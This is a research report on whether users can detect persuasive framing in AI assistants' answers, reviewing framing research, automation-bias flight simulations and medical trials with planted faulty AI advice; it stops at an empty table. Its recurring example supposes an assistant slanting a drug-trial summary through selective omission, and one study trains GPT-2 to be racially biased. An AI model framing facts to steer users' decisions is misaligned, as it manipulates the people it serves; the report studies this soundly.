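# Can users detect a persuasive framing in an AI assistant's analysis? The evidence, including research on automation bias

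## What framing and automation bias are, and how detection is measured

People ask AI assistants to summarise documents, compare products and advise on decisions. In this report, an assistant is a system that runs on a large language model and answers in prose. Its answer leaves out most of the available facts and presents the rest in a particular order and wording. Framing means presenting facts so that their selection, order, emphasis or wording favours one conclusion, even if every statement is true.

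In an invented drug trial, 1,000 patients take a drug for a year and 1,000 take a placebo. Twenty patients on the drug have a heart attack, compared with 30 on the placebo. Fifty patients stop taking the drug, and 20 stop taking the placebo. An assistant could report that the drug cut heart attacks by a third and that 95% of patients kept taking it. It could instead report that the drug prevented one heart attack per hundred patients and that patients stopped taking it two and a half times as often as the placebo. Both summaries are accurate, but the first will probably make a patient lean towards taking the drug and the second against it.

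Whether a summary influences the patient is a separate question from whether she notices the influence. Two older lines of research are relevant to both questions. Psychologists and communication scholars have studied framing since well before chatbots existed, and engineers and psychologists have studied automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated aid instead of checking it against other available information.

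### Framing

The standard demonstration of framing comes from Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*. They asked students to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease that would kill 600 people, and to choose between two programmes. One group of 152 read that under Program A "200 people will be saved", while Program B had a one-third probability of saving all 600 and a two-thirds probability of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose Program A and 28% chose Program B. Another group of 155 read the same options described in terms of deaths. Under Program C "400 people will die", while Program D had a one-third probability that nobody would die and a two-thirds probability that all 600 would. In this group, 22% chose Program C and 78% chose Program D.

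Programs A and C are identical, since 200 survivors out of 600 means 400 deaths, yet support for them differed by 50 percentage points. Tversky and Kahneman explained the reversal with prospect theory, their account of how people weigh risky outcomes. People judge an outcome as a gain or a loss from a reference point, which the wording sets, and each further unit of gain or loss counts for less than the one before. When the outcomes are described as lives saved, saving 200 people for certain is therefore worth more to them than a one-third chance of saving 600, and they take the certain option. When the outcomes are described as deaths, 400 certain deaths feel worse than a two-thirds chance of 600, and they gamble.

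Later researchers have mostly found the effect again, but at a smaller size. *Investigating Variation in Replicability* (2014) retested it and 12 other psychological effects on 36 samples with 6,344 participants. The project fixed its main analyses before collecting data. This is the core of a preregistered experiment, in which researchers record their hypotheses and analysis plan before they see any results. Gaines (2025), in *Life-or-Death Framing of Public-Health Policy in a Pandemic*, estimates that the disease effect in that project was roughly 53% to 67% of its original size. In his own version, 1,000 Americans chose between ways of loosening COVID-19 restrictions in autumn 2020, and the gap between the two wordings was only about 5 points, too small to rule out chance. Most other replications from that year found a clear effect, but none matched the 50-point gap from 1981, so that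 figure is a poor guide to how much a change of wording usually affects choices.

Researchers report the results of many experiments as an effect size, d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread of individual scores). By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

The disease problem changes only the words. Communication scholars use a broader idea of framing, usually citing Entman's *Framing* (1993). It says that to frame is to "select some aspects of a perceived reality and make them more salient" so as to promote a particular definition of the problem, account of its causes, moral judgement or remedy. Salient information is more noticeable, meaningful or memorable to the audience. Writers make information more salient through placement, repetition or association with familiar symbols. Entman gave omission equal weight.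 He observed that news coverage of the American debate before the 1991 Gulf War offered two remedies, war now or sanctions now with war likely later, and hardly mentioned negotiation between Iraq and Kuwait. Because reporters presented each side's facts and arguments, coverage could look balanced while still limiting readers to those two options.

*The Implications of Framing Effects for Citizen Competence* (Druckman, 2001) distinguishes equivalence framing from emphasis framing. Equivalence framing restates the same information in logically equal words, such as "5% unemployment" and "95% employment". Emphasis framing stresses some considerations over others, as when a speaker treats a Ku Klux Klan rally as a matter of free speech or of public safety. In the drug trial, "95% kept taking it" and "5% gave it up" are equivalence frames, while leaving out how many people gave up the placebo is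 emphasis framing. *Equivalence and emphasis frames* (Brugman, 2025) reports that about nine in ten frames in political framing experiments are emphasis frames.

Wording and information are not always easy to separate. Brugman points out that a speaker's choice between two equivalent wordings can itself carry information. Someone who mentions the two-thirds of voters in favour of a policy, and not the third against, may be hinting at support for it. Rewording by a language model makes the separation harder still. De Lima, Liu and Yang (2026), in *Stability Regimes for Framing-Sensitive Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, had a model restate factual claims in five styles without changing what they asserted, and collected 2,400 human judgements of whether such claims were true. Acceptance of false claims varied with the style (p = 0.038, a modest result), while acceptance of true claims did not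 reliably vary. But one of the styles opens with "According to a widely recognized authority", which arguably adds evidence as well as changing the wording.

A person who sees only one answer can detect and reverse equivalence framing much more easily than emphasis framing. A reader told that "95% kept taking it" can subtract from 100 to get the other wording. But if the answer omits the 20 people who gave up the dummy pill, the reader can't calculate that number and needs the trial report, a second answer that happens to mention them, or enough background knowledge to ask. Entman observed that in news, too, the counterframe is often "mostly or wholly absent from a text".

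An experiment by Tversky and Kahneman shows how much a direct comparison can reveal. They asked 150 people to make two choices together, one between a sure gain and a gamble, the other between a sure loss and a gamble. The most popular pair of answers, chosen by 73%, amounted to a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. Only 3% chose the pair that offered the same chances of winning $250 and losing $750. When a new group saw the combined outcomes of these two pairs side by side, all 86 people chose the better one.

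Frames also have weaker effects when people see competing ones. Amsalem and Zoizner (2020), in *Real, but Limited*, pooled 138 experiments on political framing and found medium-sized effects on attitudes and emotions, negligible effects on behaviour, and small effects in the more realistic studies where people saw competing frames. Someone who reads one assistant's answer is closer to seeing a single frame, at least until they look elsewhere.

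A reader can be influenced by a frame without making a mistake. Druckman reviewed the political evidence and concluded that, apart from isolated cases, citizens use frames "in a competent and well-reasoned manner". For example, a reader who learns that a rally threatens public safety has learned something relevant. Readers go wrong when they treat a selection of information as complete, which is why detection matters separately from influence.

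### Automation bias

Automation bias concerns the source of the advice more than its wording. The early evidence came from flight simulations in which people followed a faulty aid (older alerting and advisory systems are usually called aids). *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA on that research, distinguishes two errors. In a commission error, a person acts on wrong automated advice although other information contradicts it, as when a driver follows the satnav past a "road closed" sign. In an omission error, a person misses something because the aid did not report it, as when a driver misses a new speed limit, with the sign in plain view, because the satnav gave no alert.

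Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, argue that automation bias requires accessible evidence that the automated aid is wrong. By their account, a pilot who follows a bad instruction when nothing contradicts it has made an error but has not shown automation bias. They distinguish a weak form, in which the user never consults the contrary evidence, from a strong form, in which the user is aware of it and follows the aid anyway. In the literature they review, one explanation is that people save effort by letting the aid replace their own checks, and a competing one is that they trust the aid more than its record warrants. Saving effort fits the weak form and excessive trust fits the strong form, though a given case may involve both. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* reports automation bias in both novices and experts.

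These findings apply only partly to framing. A false figure in an assistant's summary can contradict the source document, and a user who ignores the contradiction commits an ordinary commission error. A slanted summary may contain nothing false. Accepting it is closest to an omission error, because the user overlooks the people who stopped taking the dummy pill when the assistant leaves them out. This comparison holds only if the user can consult the trial report. A user who has only the assistant's answer is dependent on one source, which falls outside automation bias as Jovchevski and colleagues define it.

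Over-reliance is a wider term. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, define it as reliance on language models beyond their capabilities. A more concrete definition, useful for measurement, is accepting an aid's output more often than its accuracy justifies. A user who accepts 95 of 100 answers from an assistant that is right 80 times has accepted at least 15 wrong ones. People can also rely on a system too little. Jovchevski and colleagues cite research on algorithm aversion, in which people who have seen a system fail reject its later advice even where it outperforms human judgement. A measure that counted only rejections would wrongly give these people high scores for detection.

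### Noticing, naming and self-recognition

Detecting a framing can mean several things, and a study's result depends heavily on which one it measures. Noticing, the least demanding, means that the user says the output was slanted. Naming means that the user correctly identifies what the output favoured. Self-recognition means that the user recognises that their own view or choice moved. A patient who reads the favourable summary of the drug trial might remark that it sounds like an advertisement (noticing), add that it plays up the drug's benefit (naming), and still insist that she would have wanted the drug anyway (no self-recognition).

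She may be right, and this makes self-recognition hard to measure. In the disease problem, comparing the two groups shows that the wording changed many choices. But each participant saw only one version, so nobody, including the participants, can tell which individuals would have chosen differently with the other. Researchers can ask people whether the presentation influenced them and compare their answers with the shift in the whole group. If a slanted answer shifts 50 people in 100 and only 10 report any influence, then at least 40 shifted without reporting it, although the experiment cannot identify them.

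Tversky and Kahneman thought that decision-makers are "normally unaware of alternative frames" and of how those frames could affect their preferences. This was more a judgement about the psychology of choice than a measured result, because the percentages in the disease problem record choices, not awareness. Gaines retells a supporting anecdote from Kahneman's later writing. Tversky tried the problem on public-health officials, and the wording swayed them too. When confronted with the inconsistency in the group's answers, they responded with "embarrassed silence". They recognised the effect once someone showed them both versions, a comparison that an assistant's user rarely gets.

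### Discrimination between slanted and fair output

Suppose 30% of people who use a slanted assistant call it slanted, and 25% of people who use a fair assistant call that one slanted too. Most of the 30% may reflect a general suspicion of AI, or a habit of ticking "biased" when a questionnaire raises the possibility. Only the 5-point difference reflects discrimination, the ability to tell slanted output from fair output.

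The terms for measuring detection come from signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out faint signals from noise. A hit is a slanted output that the user calls slanted, and a false alarm is a fair output that the user calls slanted. *Towards a Signal Detection Based Measure for Assessing Information Quality* (2025) explains that the theory treats how well a person can tell signal from noise separately from how readily that person reports a signal, which is called response bias. The invented figures below show why this distinction matters for helping users.

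| Condition | Hits | False alarms | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 30% | 25% | 5 points |
| General warning that AI may be biased | 60% | 55% | 5 points |
| Tool that displays the omitted facts | 60% | 25% | 35 points |

The warning doubles the hit rate without helping users tell which output to distrust. *Over-Personalization Is a Decision Failure* (2026), which studies decisions by language models rather than people, similarly holds that hits and false alarms rising together suggest response bias, whereas a loss of sensitivity tends to bring more false alarms and fewer hits. Response bias can also favour acceptance. In the experiment by De Lima and colleagues, half of the 2,400 judgements concerned true claims, yet participants judged the claim true 1,505 times.

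Researchers often combine the hit rate and false-alarm rate into a single sensitivity score, d′ ("d-prime"), which is not the same as the effect size d. They convert each rate to a position on the normal curve, then subtract the false-alarm value from the hit value. A d′ of zero means no discrimination. The d′ values for the table's rows are about 0.15, 0.13 and 0.93.

Small choices in a questionnaire can change these numbers considerably. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) asked people whether their chat partner was an AI or a human, let them answer "not sure", and left those answers out of the hit and false-alarm rates. If 100 people in a framing study read a slanted answer, and 30 call it slanted, 30 call it fair and 40 are unsure, the hit rate is 50% under this rule but 30% if the unsure are counted. A study with no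 fair version has a worse problem. It can't measure a false-alarm rate, so all the users who "noticed" the slant might have said the same of a fair answer.

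## Flight simulations in which people followed a faulty aid

In the flight simulations of the 1990s, every event had a correct response and the information needed to choose it was on the screen, so researchers could tell exactly when a participant had followed a faulty aid. Skitka's 1998 report to NASA describes five experiments from her collaboration with Kathleen Mosier, a psychologist at San Francisco State University. Two used a flight simulator and three used written scenarios.

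### An aid that failed on twelve events in a hundred

In the first experiment, 80 students each flew eight simulated flights of a little over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a symbol of their aircraft on a moving target while watching a map and four gauges. When the aircraft passed a marked point or a gauge moved into its red zone, they had to press a particular button. Half the students also had an automated aid, a message panel that announced these events and told them which button to press. The experimenters warned this group that the aid could miss events or give wrong instructions, and said that the map and gauges were always right.

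Each student faced 100 events. The aid failed to announce six of them, so a student who relied on it could make an omission error. For another six, it gave an instruction that contradicted the map or gauges, so a student who followed it made a commission error.

| Average per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Correct responses on the 88 ordinary events | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Missed events, of the 6 that the aid did not announce | 2.44 | 0.18 |
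| Wrong instructions followed, of 6 | 3.92 | not applicable |
| Correct responses on all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

Students without the aid caught nearly all of the six unannounced events, so these were easy to see for anyone watching. The researchers counted any button press, even a wrong one, as noticing the event, so the 2.44 misses are events that drew no reaction. Students made even more errors when the aid gave wrong instructions. Only one student followed none of them, and 46% followed five or all six.

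The NASA report gives the aided students' accuracy on the six unannounced events as 65%, but they missed an average of 2.44, which makes their accuracy 59%. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000), which summarises the 1999 journal article on this experiment, gives error rates of 41% with the aid and 3% without it, and these match the averages in the table. It gives 65% as the rate of commission errors, or 3.92 out of six. The NASA report probably has that figure in the wrong sentence.

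Even with these errors, the aid did more good than harm. Its users gave about 11 more correct responses on the ordinary events and about 6 fewer on the twelve where it failed. At those rates, an aid would do more harm than good if it failed on more than about one event in five. Relying on this aid was sensible overall, but the students were wrong to keep relying on it when a glance at the gauges would have shown that it was mistaken.

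The students' general suspicion of the aid gave them little protection. When they were asked afterwards how reliable it had been, their average answers implied that it had missed about 19% of events and that about 18% of its instructions were wrong. The true figure was 6% in both cases. They overestimated how often the aid erred but still followed most of its wrong instructions, which in signal detection terms means they were poor at discriminating wrong instructions from right ones.

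Students who thought that more of the aid's instructions were wrong made fewer commission errors (a correlation of −0.44), although the report's text states this relationship backwards. These students may have checked the aid because they were suspicious of it, or they may have noticed more of its mistakes because they checked. The strongest correlation, 0.66, was between commission errors and agreeing that the aid had let the student "off-load responsibility" for watching the map and gauges.

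### Prompts, training and a second crew member

The second experiment tested ways of preventing these errors. It used the same simulator and kind of aid, with 144 students, of whom 48 flew alone and 96 flew in pairs. For half of the crews, the word "Verify" appeared on the screen with every instruction from the aid. In training, the experimenters told one group that it could check the aid against the map and gauges, and ordered another to check every instruction. They gave a third group the same order and also explained what omission and commission errors are, why people make them and how to avoid them.

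The "Verify" prompt made no measurable difference, and neither did the second crew member. The co-pilots shared responsibility for watching the display, but they also had to work through a sheet of multiplication problems, which stood in for a real co-pilot's other duties. A second person who is busy may add less monitoring than one would expect from the size of the crew.

On average, students who were told only that they could check followed 3.84 of the six wrong instructions. Those ordered to check followed 3.31, but the difference could have been due to chance. Those who had learned about the two errors followed reliably fewer, but still followed 2.59, or 43%.

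No form of training reduced omission errors. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick report the same split in the 2000 journal version of this experiment. A likely reason is that a wrong instruction gives a trained person an occasion to check. When the aid fails to announce an event, nothing prompts a check, so the person has to keep watching the gauges as if the aid were not there.

### Failing to look, or looking and discounting

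A student who pressed the wrong button might never have looked at the gauge, or might have seen it and believed the aid instead. Skitka tried to separate these explanations with three written scenarios, which 200 students answered in total. In one, a pilot hears a bang and smells smoke. The flight computer reports a fire in engine 1 and recommends turning it off, but the gauges show that engine 1 is normal and engine 2 is failing. Students repeatedly chose which engine to shut down as the experimenters changed the stated reliability of the two sources. For example, the computer might be right 50% of the time and the gauges 80%.

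Each choice scored +1 if it followed the computer and −1 if it followed the gauges. A general preference for automated information would have produced a positive average, but the averages were close to zero: 0.01 in the aircraft scenario, −0.01 in a similar one about a car and 0.04 in one about a nuclear reactor. In the aircraft scenario, most students chose the more reliable source. Skitka concluded that people in the simulator had mostly failed to look at the gauges.

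The evidence for this is indirect. Students in the scenarios didn't have to check the gauges, because the readings were in the text, along with exact reliability figures that a real user would rarely have. The results show that people can weigh an aid against contrary evidence sensibly when both are in front of them, but not what the simulator students had looked at. The averages also hide differences between people. In the aircraft scenario, individual scores clustered around −0.33 and +0.33, so some students leaned towards the gauges and others towards the computer. Jovchevski and colleagues point to earlier work by Skitka's group in which the contrary data were easy to see, and participants who believed computers had better judgement were much more likely to follow the computer anyway.

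The car and reactor scenarios also suggest another explanation for some commission errors: students tended to side with whichever source recommended action. In the reactor scenario, they favoured the computer when it recommended a shutdown (an average of 0.36) and the gauges when the gauges implied one (−0.38). The simulator's aid always recommended action, so part of its influence may have come from a preference for action unrelated to computers.

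### Professional pilots

Professional pilots made the same kinds of error. Aviation Today describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco, with displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400, in which the alerting system falsely reported an engine fire. Virtually all the pilots shut down the engine, although the researchers had reminded them before the flight that five other indicators of an engine fire were available. In a questionnaire afterwards, they answered that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

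Jovchevski and colleagues describe an earlier simulation, by Mosier, Palmer and Degani (1992), in which an electronic checklist wrongly advised pilots to shut down the engine that was not on fire. Of these pilots, 75% did so, compared with 25% of those using a traditional checklist. The electronic checklist therefore accounts for a large part of the error.

In a 1998 paper, Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested whether holding pilots accountable would make them more careful, and found no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable for their performance did double-check the automation more often and made fewer errors, but the researchers added this analysis afterwards. Feeling accountable may not have been the cause, since conscientious pilots may both feel more accountable and check more. According to Jovchevski and colleagues, the more experienced pilots in this study were more prone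 to omission errors.

Mosier and colleagues also found that pilots were likely to "remember" cues that they had expected to see but that had never appeared. This is a serious problem for any study that relies on asking people what happened, because a pilot who recalls a confirming signal will sincerely report that he checked, and has no reason to think that the aid misled him. Similarly, someone who asks an assistant to compare two products could later remember reading supporting reviews that they never read. A user's own account of whether an assistant swayed them is therefore weak evidence unless a record of what they opened and read supports it.

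### Attention, trust, and the weak and strong forms of the bias

Parasuraman and Manzey, in their 2010 review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, explained both kinds of error mainly through attention. People with several tasks give less attention to whatever the aid appears to be handling. Because a good aid rarely fails, this neglect usually does no harm, and a long run without trouble encourages more of it. When the aid does fail, people may not look at the information that contradicts it, or may look without taking it in. In this account, trust matters because it governs where people direct their attention.

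The review also identified conditions that make the bias worse. Jovchevski and colleagues list several, including aids that recommend a specific action instead of supporting the user's own analysis, and aids that don't indicate their confidence in each case. An assistant that ends every comparison with one firm recommendation meets both conditions.

The simulator results only partly fit this account. Students with the aid overlooked events in plain view that nearly everyone else caught. But if they had moved their attention from the gauges to the joystick, they should have tracked the target better, and tracking did not differ significantly between the groups. Nor did the students with the aid find the session any easier. Jovchevski and colleagues also cite a 2017 review by Lyell and Coiera that found automation bias in people who had only one task to do, so competing tasks can't be the whole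 explanation. This matters for AI assistants because someone reading an answer is often doing nothing else.

Attention also explains the weak form of automation bias better than the strong form, in which people know of the contrary evidence and follow the aid anyway. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Klingbeil and colleagues as an example of the strong form. Participants studied another player's record and judged whether that player would cooperate, then decided whether to cooperate themselves. Among those who thought the other player very probably would not cooperate, 6% of the control group cooperated, compared with 44% of those given advice that encouraged cooperation and was labelled as coming from an AI. Advice labelled as an expert's had no significant effect.

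One could object that this is not bias, because it may be reasonable for someone with little confidence in their own judgement to defer to a system with a good record. Jovchevski and colleagues reply that trust is excessive when it goes beyond what the system can do, however unsure the user feels. They imagine a loan officer who tentatively judges an applicant with irregular income to be creditworthy. The officer knows that the scoring system's data include few people with that pattern of work, but still accepts its "high-risk" label because the system has generally been accurate.

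The example is persuasive because the officer knows a specific reason to doubt the system in this case. Without such a reason, a single bad outcome doesn't show that deferring was a mistake, and we have to look at many cases. Jovchevski and colleagues cite figures from a 2025 study of 28 pathology experts by Rosbach and colleagues. The experts made 560 estimates with the help of an AI and abandoned their own assessment for its recommendation 67 times. The change improved the estimate in 29 cases and overturned a correct one in 38, so when deferring changed the answer, it did harm slightly more often than it helped.

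The two forms need different remedies. Showing the missing evidence might help a user who never opens the source document, but a user who has already seen the evidence and preferred the assistant's reading needs a reason to trust that reading less. Judging by the pilots with the false fire alarm, knowing the right rule may not be enough for either user.

### How far the comparison with prose holds

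Overlooking what a summary leaves out is close to an omission error, so the simulator experiments give some grounds for concern about the patient who reads the favourable summary of the invented drug trial. Participants overlooked things in plain view when an aid did not point them out, and teaching them about this error did not help. A lesson on how assistants go wrong may therefore protect users better against false statements than against omissions. But the participants were watching gauges, and the experiments did not test whether people reading a summary would behave the same way.

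The largest difference is that the simulator task had a right answer. When a gauge enters the red zone, the student has to press a specific button within ten seconds or the event counts as missed. No such rule determines what belongs in a three-sentence summary of a drug trial. One doctor might insist on including the number of patients who stopped treatment, while another would rather use the space for side effects. Before researchers can count a reader's omission errors, they have to decide what a fair summary would have contained, and a reader who disagrees with their list has not necessarily overlooked anything.

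Researchers could avoid part of the problem by borrowing the design of Skitka's first experiment. They would give some participants the assistant's summary and others the full trial report, then compare what each group knew and decided. The difference would show what participants lost by reading the summary instead of the report, and nobody would have to decide what the summary should have said. The readers of the full report would be a weaker benchmark than Skitka's students without the aid, who missed only 3% of the critical events, because many would skim and some would miss the relevant number in a table.

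Pilots can also catch errors in a way that readers of prose mostly cannot, by checking whether the available indications agree with each other. Mosier (2009), in *Searching for coherence in a correspondence world*, distinguishes this from comparing a judgement with the outside world, as when a pilot looks out of the window for a landmark. In a modern cockpit, pilots mostly check for agreement, because the instruments are so reliable that a pilot can usually trust them if they all agree. By her account, many if not most errors of judgement in such cockpits are failures to notice that one item does not fit the rest.

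Her best-known example is the crash of an Airbus A320 near Strasbourg. The pilots apparently meant to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees, but the aircraft was in a different mode, where "−33" meant a descent of 3,300 feet per minute. They flew into a mountain several miles short of the airport. Information in the cockpit could have saved them, because it showed that the active mode did not match the approach they intended to fly.

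A slanted summary may contain no such mismatch, because facts that an assistant has selected to support one conclusion will agree with each other. A careful reader who checks the summary for consistency will find nothing wrong and may even trust it more. To discover the slant, she has to use the other method and compare the summary with something outside it.

Jovchevski and colleagues would call her mistake automation bias only if that outside evidence is accessible, meaning that a person with the expertise appropriate to the role could recognise the contradiction with suitable effort. Evidence that is technically available but takes unreasonable effort to consult does not qualify. A gauge a few centimetres from the aid's message is clearly accessible. A 60-page trial report behind a link might be accessible to a doctor but not to her patient. In that case, the patient has not neglected a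 check that she could reasonably have made, and telling her to be more vigilant would do little good. Putting the missing figure next to the summary might help more. In the scenario experiments, people who had both sources in front of them generally weighed them well, although they were also told what percentage of the time each source was right, which no reader of an assistant's answer knows.

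## Doctors given wrong or slanted advice

Unlike the patient with the drug summary, a doctor reading a scan has the evidence on the screen and the training to judge it. If she follows bad advice anyway, her mistake meets Jovchevski and colleagues' condition for automation bias, which is that the contrary evidence was accessible. Medical researchers can therefore plant errors in advice and count how many doctors follow them. Most of their experiments measure how much the advice influenced doctors, and very few test whether the doctors noticed.

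### Wrong suggestions on mammograms

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and give each a BI-RADS category, the standard classification that guides what a doctor does next. Each image came with a suggested category, which the researchers had chosen themselves but attributed to a nonexistent AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the remaining 40, 12 were wrong.

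| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggestions were right, the three groups did about equally well. When they were wrong, even the most experienced radiologists rated fewer than half of the images correctly. RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the society that published the experiment, gives this group's average experience as more than 15 years. The inexperienced radiologists were especially likely to follow suggestions that put an image in too high a category.

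The experiment doesn't show how much of the drop the suggestions caused. The researchers acknowledged that they had no comparison with radiologists reading without AI, according to the trade magazine Diagnostic Imaging. If the 12 images were harder than the rest, radiologists would have misread them more often even without AI.

In a later simulation, *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. An AI assistant produced diagnoses in every consultation, but the doctors saw them only in some, chosen at random. When the assistant's leading suggestion was wrong, doctors who could see it gave the same wrong diagnosis 55.8% of the time. Doctors who couldn't see it still gave that diagnosis 38.8% of the time, presumably because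 the symptoms that misled the assistant also misled them. So about 70% of the apparent deference would have happened anyway, and the remaining 17 points could be due to chance (p = 0.09). Doctors who could see the assistant's suggestions also had the correct diagnosis among their top three more often, in 74.6% of consultations compared with 62.3% without them.

Another mammography study did compare readings with and without AI. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, describes how ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined the same 60 cases both ways. For cancers the AI missed, their median detection rate fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. Eye tracking recorded fewer and shorter looks in these cases, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. The sample was small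 and the researchers deliberately included many AI errors, but this study is the closest medical counterpart to a summary that leaves something out. It also supports the attention-based explanation of the flight experiments more directly than those experiments did.

### Physicians trained in AI literacy

In the RSNA press release, Dratsch proposed teaching doctors how a system reaches its results and showing them its confidence level for each case. Two randomised trials in Pakistan have since tested doctors under similar conditions.

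Qazi and colleagues ran the first in the summer of 2025 and published it in *NEJM AI* in 2026. According to the preprint, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, all 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. Half could consult ChatGPT-4o's unmodified recommendations, while the other half could consult a version in which the researchers had inserted serious errors for three of the cases. Consulting ChatGPT was optional, and NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants in both groups did so.

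Three other physicians scored the diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps without knowing which advice each participant had been offered. The group with sound advice averaged 84.9%, and the group with flawed advice averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 points, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of values reasonably compatible with the data) of 8.3 to 19.7. Physicians with sound advice got the leading diagnosis right in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for those with flawed advice.

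These averages appear to cover all six cases. If the errors did harm only in the three cases where they occurred, the loss on those cases was about 28 points. However, the comparison group had good advice, so part of the difference may be help that the other physicians missed. Separating that from harm would have required a group without ChatGPT. Sánchez also points out that the trial can't show whether untrained physicians would have done worse, because every participant had taken the course. It shows only that physicians were still vulnerable after the course.

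Wrong advice may mislead doctors whether or not it comes from a machine. Sánchez describes an experiment in which physicians received the same wrong advice, labelled as coming from either an AI or a human expert, and their accuracy fell by a similar amount under both labels. In the cooperation experiment by Klingbeil and colleagues, by contrast, only the AI label had a significant effect. Doctors are used to asking colleagues for a second opinion, which may explain why the label mattered less to them.

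Doctors can also make too little use of good advice. In a trial by Goh and colleagues that Sánchez reviews, 50 physicians worked through difficult cases with or without GPT-4. Their median scores were 76% with it and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The trial didn't establish why the physicians gained so little from using GPT-4. They may have prompted it badly or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression. A doctor who rejects good advice and accepts bad advice has trouble telling the two apart.

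The second trial tested a way to help physicians tell correct recommendations from wrong ones. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases and let them all consult the same recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on medical benchmarks, along with a numerical rating and a coloured light for each recommendation.

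According to ClinicalTrials.Veeva, which reproduces the trial's registration, three models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) each rated their confidence in the recommendation, and the average determined the colour of the light. The light was red if the average was below ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy, orange if it was above this but below 100%, and green if all three models were fully confident. For example, if the benchmark accuracy were 80% and the ratings were 90%, 70% and 65%, the average would be 75% and the physician would see a red light.

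Physicians who saw the two cues scored 7.6 points higher (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), so the true benefit could be trivial or substantial. Because they received both cues together, we can't tell which one helped. The benchmark figure is the same in every case, so it works like a general warning. Only the light can flag a particular recommendation, so if physicians got better at telling good recommendations from bad ones, the light is the more likely reason.

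This kind of light might do little against framing. The models checked recommendations for errors that the researchers had planted. The favourable summary of the drug trial contains only true statements, so models that checked it for accuracy could reasonably give it a green light. A patient might then trust the summary more than she would have without the light.

### Students who knew that the AI had influenced them

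In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026) asked 185 second-year medical students to rate how much a chatbot had influenced their reasoning, which is unusual in this research. Before giving the rating, the students heard a lecture on what AI can and cannot do, ranked the possible diagnoses for a case, consulted the chatbot and ranked the diagnoses again.

Accuracy rose overall, most of all among students who had started with poor rankings. It improved for 65 students and worsened for 26. Both groups rated the AI as more influential than did students whose accuracy had not changed, so on average they could tell that it had influenced them. But the students it had misled were aware of its influence much as the students it had helped were, and their ratings did not suggest that they could tell good influence from bad.

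These students could notice the chatbot's influence more easily than most users, because they had written down a first ranking and could compare it with their second. Most people who ask an assistant for advice have no such record. A student who remembers moving pneumonia from third place to first needs little insight to report that the chatbot mattered. The exercise also had no group that ranked the diagnoses twice without AI, so some of the changes may have come from taking a second look at the case.

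Interviews suggest that doctors expect to resist bad advice better than the experiments indicate. In *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, a study of trainee general practitioners in Germany, most participants insisted that the decision remained theirs. One said of an AI's answer, "I would never simply adopt it or rely on it." Some thought that younger or less experienced physicians were more susceptible, and three acknowledged a case in which the output had come close to influencing them strongly. The interviews can't show how often these trainees followed bad advice, but the experiments give little reason to trust such confidence.

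### The same biased advice worded as an instruction or an observation

The experiments described so far gave doctors a mix of right and wrong advice. *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2022) tested advice that treated some groups of people differently from others, and also varied the wording of that advice, so it connects automation bias directly with framing.

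The researchers recruited 438 clinicians and 516 laypeople online. Each participant read eight summaries of calls to a fictitious crisis line, all about men in a mental-health emergency, and decided whether to send medical help or contact the police. The researchers told participants to call the police only if the man might turn violent. They randomly varied whether a summary described the man as white or African-American, and whether it mentioned that he was Muslim.

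One group decided without AI. The others saw the output of a language model, GPT-2, in either a fair or a biased version. The biased version was much more likely to favour police help when the man was African-American or Muslim, and the researchers needed only 2,000 short example sentences to train this bias into it. Some participants saw the output phrased as an instruction, such as "our model thinks you should call for police help". Others saw it phrased as an observation, "our model has flagged this call for risk of violence". When the model favoured medical help, participants in the instruction condition saw a recommendation to send it, and those in the observation condition saw no flag.

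Adam and colleagues report the results as odds ratios. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not. Suppose clinicians called the police for 30% of white men, which is odds of 0.43. An odds ratio of 1.54 would mean odds of 0.66 for African-American men, so clinicians would call the police for about 40% of them. A ratio of 1 means the groups received equal treatment.

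| Odds ratio for calling the police | No AI | Biased model, instruction | Biased model, flag |
|---|---|---|---|
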